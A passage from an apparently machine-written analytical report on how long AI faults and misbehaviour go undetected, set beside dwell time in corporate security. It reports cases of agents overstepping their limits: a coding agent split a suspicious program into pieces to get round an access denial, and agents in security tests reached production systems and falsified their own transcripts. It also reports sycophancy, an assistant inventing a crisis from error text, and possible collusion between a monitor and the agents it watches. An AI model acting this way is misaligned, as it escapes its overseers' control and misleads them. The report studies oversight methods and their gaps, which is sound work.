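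People can also plant only the faults they have thought of. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviors may not be representative of those in real models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training on one behavior may leave clearer traces inside a model than misalignment that develops gradually, which would make their models easier to audit. Planted faults can also be harder to detect than real ones. Taylor and colleagues trained models directly to underperform, whereas a real model might reason about doing so in writing, where a monitor could read it.

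Searchers' expectations also differ. Someone who knows that a model may contain a planted fault has good reason to keep looking after the first hour. Auditors at a company whose last 50 audits found nothing may stop sooner, and they are more likely to explain away a strange answer.

StepShield measures part of the active interval, from the first harmful act to the alarm. Its largest gap is that it can't measure a dormant interval. Its runs last from 3 to 20 steps, with an average of about 13, and harm can begin no later than the second-to-last step, so at most 18 steps can pass before it. There is also nothing to detect during those steps, because the model that wrote the run was simply instructed to misbehave at a certain step.

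Audits have the opposite limitation. Their faults exist before the search begins, but researchers time only the search. None of these tests leaves a fault in a working agent for months while staff change, logs expire and the owner updates the model. In the longest experiment on planted memories described earlier, Das and colleagues tested whether an entry still worked after 100 sessions, but did not measure how long the agent's owner would take to notice it.

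## Detection time in running AI systems

Accidental faults in real systems sometimes go undetected for weeks or months. The most detailed account, *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), documents 22 failures that persisted in a single personal assistant while its automatic checks showed nothing wrong.

Wu, an independent researcher, owns and operates the assistant. It runs on one Mac, exchanges messages with its owner over WhatsApp and Discord, and handles about 40 scheduled jobs, such as an evening digest. It had been in continuous use since early March 2026. The 22 failures date from the eight weeks between April 9 and June 2, a rate of nearly three a week.

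### How long the failures stayed silent

Wu gives the range of silences as 13 hours to 60 days, but also mentions a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. Silence is closest to the active interval, because it begins when the system starts to fail, not when somebody introduces the fault.

The 13-hour failure began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The software around the agent treated any text in that file as an instruction to answer with a fixed code word unless something needed attention. Another component deleted the code word from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies.

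In the 60-day failure, macOS blocked a backup to an external disk because the backup program lacked a permission. Wu describes the 60 days as a silence in one passage and as an investigation in another. Six explanations failed over several weeks before the operating system's log showed the cause, so Wu must have known for much of that time that the backup wasn't working. If detection means that a person recognizes the problem, it came weeks before day 60, and the remaining time was spent on diagnosis.

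The diagnosis was slow partly because the tools for inspecting the disk lacked the same permission, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal. An audit of an agent's memory could go wrong the same way if the auditor's tool cannot open part of it.

Wu sorts the failures by how they escaped notice:

| Why nobody noticed | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system or a messaging app behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length |
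| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Software lost or garbled an error message | 5 | A digest failed with "Bad Gateway", which hid the fact that a free quota had run out |
| The model turned an error into false content | 4 | The assistant reported a crisis that had not happened |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

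The invented crisis began when a malformed character in text from the web cut a request short. The resulting error messages ended up in a cache that was supposed to hold summaries of Wu's notes for a nightly job. A model prompted to find trends in this material wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the assistant sent out as a routine digest. Wu calls such failures "fail-plausible". A conventional program that receives error messages in place of data will often crash or print obvious nonsense, but a language model can turn them into a readable article, which makes people less likely to notice the failure.

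### Who noticed

About 70% of the failures were found when a person read the assistant's messages and thought something looked wrong, such as a shallow digest or a missing analysis. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 configuration checks kept passing during most of the failures. Wu acknowledges that this is partly a selection effect, because a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent failure. The 70% is therefore a share of only the faults that the tests missed.

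Wu may also be an unusually attentive user, who sets aside half an hour a week to look for problems in the output. Giving 1,000 assistants the same attention would take 500 hours a week, or about 12 full-time workers. Wu now uses a language model for part of this work, having it criticize the previous day's messages. The model found real faults, including an invented claim, but it also had bugs and once reported that a complete text had been cut off.

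Partway through the study, Wu examined the first 15 failures to see whether the configuration checks in place at the time could have caught them. The checks could not have fully prevented any of the 15, though they might have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, they did not cover that kind of problem at all. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

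The zero is weaker evidence against the checks than it seems, because Wu judged them only on faults they had missed. A fault caught in advance would not have become a silent failure. Still, the results support Wu's view that such checks mainly stop old faults from returning. If so, the time to detect a new kind of fault depends on something else, such as a person who reads the output.

### Breaking things on purpose

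Sixty-seven of Wu's checks, about 8% of the final total, had never worked because their instructions were in a field that the checking program did not read. For each one, the program ran an empty instruction and recorded a pass. Wu says this went on for months. Wu found the problem after deliberately breaking the rule behind a new check and seeing that the check still passed.

Wu now tests every new check by introducing the violation it should catch, confirming that the alarm goes off, and then undoing the change. Without this test, a broken check looks the same as a working one that has found nothing. In the inspection formula Δ(1/q − 1/2), a broken check has q = 0, so the expected delay is infinite however often the check runs.

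One deliberate violation shows only that the check can catch that violation. Estimating q would take many different violations. Wu also tried 16 damaging changes on the live code, ten based on past failures and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu had added more checks in response to earlier misses. This method can't reveal gaps that nobody has thought of, which were the main problem in the 15 failures Wu examined.

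All these figures come from one system with one human operator. Wu and an AI model, Claude, classified the failures without independent reviewers, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and the paper. Failures that were still silent at the end of the study are truncated, although Wu calls the data right-censored. No recorded silence could have lasted much longer than three months, because the system was no older than that.

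The failures were also ordinary faults, not caused by an attacker or a misaligned model. An agent that concealed its behavior would probably leave fewer signs in its output, so the share of failures caught by reading the output could be far below 70%.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI uses a model to read the records of far more agents than a person could follow. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the company monitors the coding agents its own staff use. These agents can access some internal systems and read the code of their own safeguards. After a session ends, GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole record, including the agent's written reasoning and tool use. It labels suspicious cases by category and severity, and people examine those cases.

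As of March 2026, the system covered more than 99.9% of this traffic and reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its end. It had reviewed tens of millions of runs over five months. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level, including many that OpenAI's testers had staged. Even if there were only 20 million runs, the moderate cases would be about one in 20,000.

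OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage or scheming. The typical problem was an agent that tried too hard to finish its task. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious program into harmless-looking pieces, before it used a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this behavior. Rewriting them made such incidents rarer but did not stop them.

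The 30-minute figure covers only the time between the end of a session and the monitor's flag, not the full dwell time. Suppose an agent copies a secret key one hour into a six-hour session. The session ends five hours later, the monitor flags it 30 minutes after that, and an engineer reads the flag 12 hours later. The active interval is 17.5 hours, even though the monitor met its 30-minute target.

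The figure also leaves out misbehavior that the monitor misses. If a fault causes misbehavior once a month and the monitor recognizes half of the incidents, the first flag comes after two months on average, even if every review is on time. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, which is some indirect evidence that it misses little. Under the capture–recapture formula, this complete overlap implies that the monitor missed nothing. But the formula requires independent channels, and employees and the monitor may both notice blatant behavior and overlook subtle behavior. The number of employee reports also matters, because with only ten, a monitor that misses a quarter of such cases would still have a 6% chance of flagging them all. The monitor also achieved a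 perfect score in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI says that test was easier than real use in several respects.

A more basic objection is that the monitor is itself an OpenAI model, so if the agents were scheming, it might collude with them by not reporting it. An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitoring agrees that collusion is a concern, and says the company checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models. The researcher still thinks it makes sense to rely mainly on the strongest models for now, because most of the misalignment OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task.

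Using several models should help, although models from one company may have the same blind spots. The rest of the reply is partly circular, since OpenAI learns how its agents misbehave largely from the monitor. If the monitor were hiding scheming, OpenAI might see only overeager agents. Runs with planted scheming would test the monitor more directly, provided it couldn't distinguish them from real runs.

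The coverage figure applies only to internal coding, not to research evaluations like the one behind the Hugging Face incident.

### Cases with known dates

Measuring dwell time requires a case with a known start and end, so a count of alerts isn't enough. Companies have published both for a few faults in AI products, though some of these faults affected chatbots or the software behind them rather than agents.

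One of the quickest detections followed an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that reached a huge number of users at once. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025. After the update, the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Measured from the start of the release, detection took three days and containment took five.

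Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt before the release that the model was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its formal evaluations looked good and a small group of users liked the update. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI suspects that a new training reward based on users' ratings contributed to the flattery, so unsurprisingly, a trial of whether users liked the model did not reveal the problem. The users in the trial had the faulty model before April 24, so the problem began somewhat earlier than that date.

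Three faults in Anthropic's Claude models took longer to identify, even though users complained about them too. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes them to bugs in the software that runs the models, so they are not examples of misalignment. The first began on August 5, 2025, when about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the problem more common, and it peaked at 16% of requests during one hour on August 31. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on September 4.

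The models of detection delay would roughly predict the difference from the GPT-4o case, because a change in the model's general manner is easier to notice than a fault in one request out of 125. Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the bug, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

The other two bugs came with software changes on August 25 and 26. One put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on September 2. The other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic reversed that change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fit the same bug and reversed it there on September 12. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change anyway, so it may have removed a fault from that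 model that it never detected.

This last bug also had a dormant interval. The underlying flaw was in the compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for the chips. A workaround from December 2024 kept the flaw from taking effect until engineers removed the workaround about eight months later.

Anthropic's status page *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on September 17, when Anthropic was still extending the routing fix to customers using Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service.

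#### Planted compromises

Salesloft owns Drift, a chatbot for company websites, and held access tokens that connected it to customers' databases at Salesforce, a business software company. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an intruder used stolen tokens to copy data from many of these databases, beginning as early as August 8, 2025. Salesloft announced on August 20 that it had detected a security issue that day, and it revoked the tokens. Detection took 12 days if measured from August 8, which is one of several possible onsets.

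The Record's *Salesloft* reports that Mandiant's investigators found the intruder had already entered Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site for storing code, in March, which makes the dwell time about five months. The intruder also used tokens for Drift's email connection on August 9, but Larsen and colleagues did not confirm this until August 28, 19 days later.

Customers may have learned of the theft later than Salesloft did. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that on August 20 Salesloft asked them to reconnect the application but did not indicate that tokens had been stolen. Google's public warning followed on August 26. A monitor that read only the chatbot's answers would probably not have helped, because the intruder could use the tokens without changing anything the chatbot wrote.

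The onset of the postmark-mcp theft is clear, but the detection date is not. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) also dates the malicious version to September 17, 2025. Koi says its software flagged that version as soon as it appeared, but doesn't say when a researcher followed up the alert. Koi sells the software, so it has an interest in reporting a short delay. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates from September 26, so somebody had recognized the theft within nine days. Organizations that had installed the tool and missed the news would have had longer dwell times.

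#### Agents that left their tests

The best-documented cases from the second half of 2026 involve agents that reached real systems during security tests. On July 23, after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts of its own tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic had announced by July 31. One Claude model accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

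The search took eight days at most, but the dwell time runs from the date of each test. Anthropic already had the transcripts, so it could have found the incidents sooner if it had looked. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company had found a fourth case by September 10. Unless that case happened after July, the first review had either missed it or not yet reached it.

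A case from October shows how little time a defender may have, though it was an outside intrusion. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic's monitoring reportedly noticed some of the activity before Cathedral told the company about it, and Anthropic cut off the access the same day. The evidence for such fast detection is weak because it comes from a second-hand summary, AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026).

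| Case | Onset | Detection | Interval | Who noticed | How firm the dates are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | 3 days | OpenAI staff, helped by user feedback | Firm for the general release, but trial users had the update earlier |
| Claude routing error | August 5, 2025 | By September 4 | At most 30 days | Users, then Anthropic staff | Onset firm, detection known only to precede the fix |
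| Claude stray characters | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | At most 8 days | Users, then Anthropic staff | Onset firm, detection no later than the reversal |
| Claude compiler bug, Haiku 3.5 | August 25 or 26, 2025 | By September 4 | At most 10 days | Users, then Anthropic staff | Anthropic gives both onset dates |
| postmark-mcp | September 17, 2025 | By September 26 | At most 9 days | Koi | Onset firm, date of human recognition unpublished |
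| Drift, from the data theft | August 8, 2025 | August 20 | 12 days | Salesloft | Onset is the earliest known theft, detection firm |
| Drift, from the first intrusion | March 2025 | August 20 | About 5 months | Salesloft | Onset known only to the month |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | July 20 | 9 days | OpenAI staff, after Hugging Face | Firm, mainly from OpenAI's records |
| Claude in security tests, three cases | Before July 23, 2026 | July 23 to 31 | Not calculable from these dates | Anthropic staff | Only the period of detection is known |

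A median of these intervals would mean little because two rows describe the same intrusion, OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the other seven, and the table includes only cases that somebody found and a company chose or was pressed to disclose. The table also contains no misaligned tendency that stayed hidden for long after a known start. GPT-4o's sycophancy comes closest, but it was conspicuous. The habit of mentioning goblins lasted through several generations of OpenAI's models, but it grew too gradually to have a clear start date.

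### Why so few figures exist

Rao and colleagues' NIST report, AI 800-4, collects reasons why AI systems are hard to monitor after release. It draws on three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants and on a review of 87 papers. It gathers opinions and examples, so it can't show how common each obstacle is, but several would directly affect a measurement of dwell time.

One obstacle is the lack of baselines. Workshop participants wanted a record of normal performance and agreed-upon thresholds for how far a system may depart from it before someone investigates. Without such a record, a company may be unable to tell when a change began, even after finding the fault. Similarly, in August 2025 Anthropic could not distinguish the first complaints about the routing error from ordinary ones.

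Participants also lacked ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with a system's output. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such answers as often late, costly or unavailable once a system is in use. Suppose an agent wrongly approves an invoice in March, and an accountant discovers the error in December. Until then, the approval looks like all the others in the log. The company must review old decisions to date the first harmful act, and it may not have the staff to check them all.

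There is no agreement on how often to check, either. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The interval between checks has a large effect on detection time. If each check independently finds half of all faults, the inspection formula gives a mean delay of 1.5 days for daily checks and 135 days for checks every 90 days.

Deceptive behavior is the only barrier that Rao and colleagues list specifically under security. They cite warnings that a model could cooperate while observed and pursue other goals when detection is unlikely. One participant asked how to tell whether a model is trying to subvert its own monitoring. Missing baselines and ground truth mostly make dwell time harder to measure, but deception could also make it look shorter than it is, because concealed faults would never enter a company's records.

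Companies that do know both dates may have little reason to publish them. Participants mentioned weak incentives to report incidents and said much of the relevant information is proprietary. Some did not know where to report a model's misbehavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Existing incident databases use different criteria, and participants thought incident monitoring depended too heavily on news coverage. Wu suggests that every AI incident report should state how long the failure went undetected and who noticed it.

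## Logging and threat hunting

A company can state how long a failure went undetected, as Wu suggests, only if it has records that show when the failure began. In enterprise security, many of these records come from endpoint monitoring software, which logs the programs that run on laptops and servers, the files they change and the addresses they contact. Central logs combine these records with others from login systems, email and network equipment, which helps defenders notice an intruder sooner and helps investigators work out afterwards when the intruder arrived.

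### From a record to an alert

In the invented intrusion described at the beginning, an attacker logged in to a laptop on March 2 and an analyst recognized the intrusion on March 11. It might have left these records:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 9:00 | Login system | J. Lee's account logs in to laptop 14 from a new address |
| March 2, 9:12 | Endpoint monitor on laptop 14 | Lee's account starts a command-line tool |
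| March 2, 9:30 | File server | Lee's account opens a session from laptop 14 |
| March 4, 8:59 | File server | Lee's account copies 6,000 files to laptop 14 |

Each record could have an innocent explanation, since people log in from hotels and some copy a lot of files before a long flight. The pattern becomes visible when software joins the records by account and machine, which works only if the clocks are synchronized. If the file server's clock were 40 minutes slow, Lee's session there would seem to start at 8:50, ten minutes before the login, and investigators might search for an earlier break-in that never happened.

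The simplest alert rules flag a known sign of attack, such as an address that an extortion group has used before. Others flag departures from normal behavior, as when an employee who usually opens 30 files a day copies 6,000. A rule of the second type raised the alert on March 4. A rule that combines records could have raised it sooner, for example by flagging a login from a new address followed within an hour by a session on a server the employee has never used. That rule would have fired at 9:30 on March 2. With the same seven-day wait in the queue, the dwell time would have been about seven days instead of nine.

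The same records help show when the intrusion began. The analyst starts with the copied files, looks up earlier sessions on Lee's account and finds the login from the new address. The analyst then searches everyone's logins for that address. If it also appears in a colleague's logins on February 20, the intrusion began at least ten days earlier than it seemed.

### How long to keep the logs

A threat hunt can go back only as far as the logs do. BRICKSTORM intrusions last nearly 400 days on average, but logs are usually kept for only 90, so victims often can't see how the intruder got in or be sure they have closed the opening. Mandiant recommends sending logs from network devices to central storage because the devices have little room for them.

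Many companies keep logs for far less than 90 days. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), a report on 661 of its own cases from November 2024 to October 2025, lists missing logs among its most common findings. Cases where logs had expired doubled from the year before, largely because some firewalls keep them for only seven days, or even 24 hours, by default. In 42% of cases, investigators knew the attacker had used stolen passwords or similar credentials but not how the attacker got them.

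The US government has tried to set a minimum standard for logging at its own agencies. In 2021, after intruders had reached federal networks through an update to SolarWinds' network software, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31. According to Splunk, which sells log software, the memorandum required agencies to keep logs for 30 months. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed an August 2023 deadline to reach the third level of the memorandum's logging standard. The agencies blamed a lack of staff, technical problems and limited sharing of threat information.

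The budget office rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, and replaced it with M-26-14. Vought (2026), in *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, explains that keeping large quantities of logs without a clear use had proved neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new minimum is six months of logs that analysts can search immediately and twelve months that they can retrieve with some preparation. That would be about a month too short to reach the start of a typical BRICKSTORM intrusion. Thirty months would have been enough, but a longer requirement is of little use if most agencies fail to meet it.

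The new deadlines don't require agencies to meet the new six-month minimum. They run from the date CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, published a technical guide. *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started* (Barmettler, 2026) gives that date as August 20, 2026, so agencies' plans were due by November 18. By July 6, 2027, agencies must reach the "Advanced" level, which requires only three months of searchable logs. The six-month minimum applies only at the next level up, which has no deadline.

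Keeping logs longer can also make a company's dwell time look worse, because investigators can trace old intrusions further back. A company that installs endpoint monitoring and extends its log retention in the same month may detect intruders sooner but still report a longer median dwell time. Before-and-after comparisons need to account for changes in log retention.

### Did monitoring cause the fall in dwell time?

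Mandiant says that espionage groups deliberately target routers and similar equipment because these devices usually lack endpoint monitoring. The average dwell time for BRICKSTORM, which runs on such devices, is about 28 times the median for all of Mandiant's 2025 cases.

Much of that difference probably comes from the attackers. Groups that write their own malware for network devices are unusually skilled and patient, and they would be hard to find on a laptop too. The BRICKSTORM average is only about three times the 122-day median for espionage cases, and part of that gap comes from comparing an average with a median. The attackers' choice of device is some evidence that monitoring hinders them, but spies might choose network devices anyway because a whole organization's passwords and data pass through them.

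#### The same attackers against two organizations

CISA has run tests in which the attackers' skill was roughly constant. Its red teams imitate sophisticated intruders and, according to CISA, measure potential dwell time on a network. CISA's August 2026 advisory describes simultaneous tests at two organizations, one in government services and one in water supply. The teams used similar methods in both (Compliance Hub, 2026).

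Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that one organization's security staff isolated the affected machines within minutes, while the other did not know about the intrusion until CISA told it. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the second organization had received alerts from its endpoint monitoring but struggled to act on them. The dwell time continued after these alerts because no responsible person recognized an intrusion.

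The faster organization also had only partial success. After it stopped the first intrusion, the testers continued as if an attacker had already gained access. ExecutiveGov says the staff intercepted some of this later activity, but the testers still took full control of the network.

Two organizations are too few to show how much time monitoring saves, and these two also differed in size and funding. The tests do show that buying the software isn't enough. CISA advised filtering alerts better and removing internal barriers that slow a response. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes an earlier test in which the organization relied too heavily on endpoint monitoring and had too little protection at the network level, so the testers could compromise it without the staff stopping them.

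#### Monitored customers and emergency cases

In Sophos's latest data, the median dwell time was 2 days for customers who pay it to monitor their systems and 5 days for companies that call it in an emergency. The previous year's medians were 1 day and 7 days, according to SC Media's *MDR vs IR*.

Ransomware doesn't explain the gap. Ransomware cases tend to be short, and they made up 65% of the emergency cases in the earlier data and 29% of the monitored ones, which should have made the emergency median lower. A bigger problem is how cases enter the data. A monitored customer becomes a case when Sophos' analysts see something serious, perhaps within hours. Other companies usually call after they have discovered the attack themselves, often because it has already done damage. The data also leave out intruders that the monitoring missed, and they come from Sophos, which sells the monitoring.

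Sophos' overall median dwell time depends heavily on which cases the firm counts. SecurityBrief UK reports that it fell from four days to two when Sophos began to include monitored customers. The median is now three days, which Sophos describes as a decrease and attributes to both faster attackers and faster defenders.

The timing of attacks on Active Directory, the system that controls accounts on most corporate Windows networks, supports the attackers' part more than the defenders'. In the earlier data, attackers took a median of 11 hours to try to access it. In the latest data, the median was 3.4 hours, while the time from that attempt to detection rose by 16%.

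#### Fraud by employees

Employee fraud is a useful comparison because the culprit already has legitimate access, as an AI agent does. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, which lasted a median of 12 months before detection. The median was 9 months at organizations that actively monitored their data for signs of fraud and 16 months at those that didn't.

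Monitoring probably didn't save all of those seven months. Of the 18 anti-fraud measures in the survey, 17 were associated with shorter frauds, including a code of conduct, which can't detect anything. The median fraud lasted 12 months at organizations with a code of conduct and 18 months at those without one. Organizations that take one precaution tend to take others. Among victim organizations with at least 100 employees, 58% had data monitoring, compared with 17% of smaller ones, and the larger organizations were also more likely to have each of the other 17 measures.

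ACFE's figures on how frauds came to light give another reason for doubt. Of 1,044 cases, automated monitoring revealed 50, or about 5%. Roughly half of the victims had such monitoring, so it directly revealed about one in ten of the frauds at those organizations. Even if these were the shortest cases, the median for all cases there would be at the 44th percentile of the remaining ones, and a shift that small is unlikely to account for the difference between 16 months and 9. Monitoring may also help indirectly, such as by giving auditors better data, but the survey can't separate this from the effects of being a well-run organization.

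Frauds detected by automated monitoring had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by a tip and 24 months for those reported by the police. ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster. However, some frauds are easier for software to recognize, and the harder ones continue until someone reports them.

Monitoring probably shortened dwell time in enterprise security, because these comparisons all support that conclusion despite having different weaknesses. None of them gives a reliable estimate of the reduction in days.

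### A threat hunt

Alerts detect only what somebody has written a rule for. A threat hunt begins with a guess about what an intruder might have done without triggering an alert. The following hypothetical hunt starts from a real Sophos case, in which attackers took over employees' email accounts and created rules that moved certain messages to the RSS folder. Most people never open that folder, so the rules hid the attack from the account holders. The attackers could also return after nearly a week without a new security prompt, because the stolen sessions were still valid.

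Suppose a security analyst at another company reads about this and suspects that someone has done the same there.

1. **Hypothesis.** An intruder controls at least one email account and is hiding messages in the RSS folder.
2. **Records.** The analyst needs the creation dates of mailbox rules and the login history of each account. The company has kept both for six months.
3. **Search.** A search for rules that move mail to the RSS folder returns nine results.
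4. **Checks.** Seven employees confirm that they made the rule themselves. The other two know nothing about it, and in both cases someone had logged in from the same unfamiliar address a few minutes earlier.
5. **Finding.** A search for that address reveals a third account, which the intruder first used 71 days ago and where there is no suspicious rule.

The dwell time is 71 days, unless older evidence turns up. If the company had kept only 30 days of logs, the analyst might have found the rules, which remain in the mailboxes, but not the login that dates the onset. The analyst can now turn the search into a permanent alert. Finding nothing would have shown only that nobody was using this trick in the accounts and months searched.

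The hunt also depended on joined records, because the third account had no suspicious rule and the analyst found it only by following the address from one set of records to another. Vought's memorandum requires logs that support this kind of search, both for known signs of attack and for unusual behavior by users or systems.

The share of intruders that threat hunts find on real networks is hard to estimate because nobody knows how many intruders there are. Red-team tests make this share measurable because the testers know which traces they left. The CISA team that measures potential dwell time then works with the organization's staff to improve their hunting, especially for unknown threats.

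### An inventory of agents

The same methods could work for AI agents, but a company first has to know which agents it has. An employee can start one on a laptop without telling anyone, and its activity won't be logged unless someone has set up logging. Participants in the NIST workshops described by Rao and colleagues said that employees who use AI services through personal accounts pose a similar problem.

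Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether software can find unregistered agents on Windows computers. Many ordinary developer tools stay connected to an outside service and run commands, as agents do, so a search for this behaviour would flag them too. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service, and that no rule based only on connections and commands can tell the two apart.

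In one study, researchers ran 12 AI agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads five times each on one workstation. Two rules based on behavior flagged every harmless workload. The researchers' own detector also considers which service a program contacts, which AI tools are installed and what the tools' configuration files contain. It flagged none of the harmless workloads and detected each agent in most of its runs.

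The detector did worse with agents that ran intermittently, catching them in about one scan in three. It is meant to scan once an hour, so if scans succeed independently, the inspection formula Δ(1/q − 1/2) gives a mean delay of 2.5 hours. Scans may not be independent, since an agent that runs only between ten and quarter past the hour could escape every scan made on the hour. The detector also misses very short-lived agents, agents inside a Linux system within Windows, and agents that reach their model through an undeclared relay. Agents that run in the cloud leave no trace on the laptop and were outside the scope of the study.

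Some evidence suggests that unregistered agents and tools are common. Canale and Soulis cite a security vendor's estimate that roughly a third of the AI companies use is visible to their security programs. If that is right, a company that keeps perfect logs for every registered agent would still have no records for most of its AI. Finding an unregistered agent doesn't reveal whether it has misbehaved, and if logging begins only then, any earlier misbehavior may be impossible to date.

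### What to record

In the Harbor Clearing example, an assistant saved a false payment rule on day 0 and first acted on it on day 40. The example shows what each type of record contributes.

| Record | What it shows in this case |
|---|---|
| Inventory of agents | Which assistant wrote the summary, who is responsible for it and when it went into service |
| Prompts and other text the agent read | The imported note that contained the false instruction |
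| Tool calls and their results | The expense record the assistant opened and the summary it saved |
| Visible reasoning | The explanation the assistant wrote before it chose a recipient |
| Memory writes with their source | The rule saved on day 0 and the note it came from |
| Model and tool versions | Whether anything changed shortly before the first wrong summary |

A shared identifier for each run lets investigators join these records, much as the account name did in the network intrusion. The records should be stored where the agent can't change them, since some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their own transcripts.

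Conventional logs cover only part of this. Vought's memorandum lists eleven activities that federal logs must support, such as identifying the account behind an operation and the data it changed, but none is specific to AI agents. A conventional log of the Harbor Clearing case would show that the assistant's account opened an expense record and saved a summary, as it does every day. Without the record of memory writes, the earliest sign of trouble would be the wrong summary on day 40, and investigators would calculate a dwell time of 7 days instead of 47.

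### Searching old runs for a new sign

OpenAI's monitor reviews each session of the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of the session ending, but it can look only for misbehavior it can recognize at the time. When staff learn of a new sign of misbehavior, they have to search the old records again.

Suppose the company in the example has 1,000 assistants with separate memories. On day 50, after tracing the wrong payment to the saved rule, the IT staff search all the assistants' memory records for "Harbor Clearing". They find the rule in six others. Two of these have already named the wrong recipient without anyone noticing. The other four have not yet acted on the rule, so the staff can delete it before it does any harm.

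This search would miss an attacker who used another company name. A broader search would compare the recipient in every past summary with the one in the expense record. If the assistants have written 50,000 summaries in six months and the names differ in 0.5% of them for innocent reasons, such as a company changing its name, the staff would have 250 false leads. Checking them at ten minutes each would take about 42 hours. A general-purpose monitor could look for more kinds of misbehavior, but if it wrongly flagged 5.6% of the runs, as the language-model judge did in StepShield's main comparison, the staff would have 2,800 false leads to check, which would take about 467 hours.

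Records of tool versions allow another kind of search. When Koi announced that version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp was copying emails, a company with such records could have listed every agent that had used that version and every email sent since the update. Without them, it would have had to inspect its machines one by one, and might have found no trace on machines updated or replaced since then.

Anthropic searched old records in this way in July 2026, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review its own test transcripts.

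### Privacy, cost and scattered records

A full record of an agent's work contains whatever the agent has read, including customers' emails and personnel files. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that companies may be legally unable to share such logs without consent. Removing names may not make the logs anonymous, because the times and details of an agent's actions can sometimes identify its user.

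Deleting the text early protects users but prevents later searches for signs of misbehavior that nobody yet knows to look for. One compromise is to keep the full text for perhaps 90 days and the tool calls, memory writes and version numbers for much longer. Under this policy, investigators in the Harbor Clearing case could still date the rule after a year, but they could no longer read the note it came from. Memory entries can also contain personal information, so the policy reduces the privacy risk without removing it.

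Cost is also a reason to require fewer records. Participants in the NIST workshops described comprehensive monitoring as expensive, particularly for agents that work on long tasks. M-21-31 suggests that organizations can fail to comply when a rule requires more than they can manage. A shorter list of records that companies keep may be more useful for dating faults than a complete list that most abandon. Memory writes are a good candidate for the shorter list because they are short and there is often no other way to date a planted entry.

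The records of one task may also be split among the model's provider, the company that runs the agent, and the operators of outside tools. Joining them requires an identifier that all their systems share, but Rao and colleagues describe identifiers for agents as neither standardized nor mature. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the July attack but couldn't tell from it which model was responsible.

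### When the written reasoning is wrong

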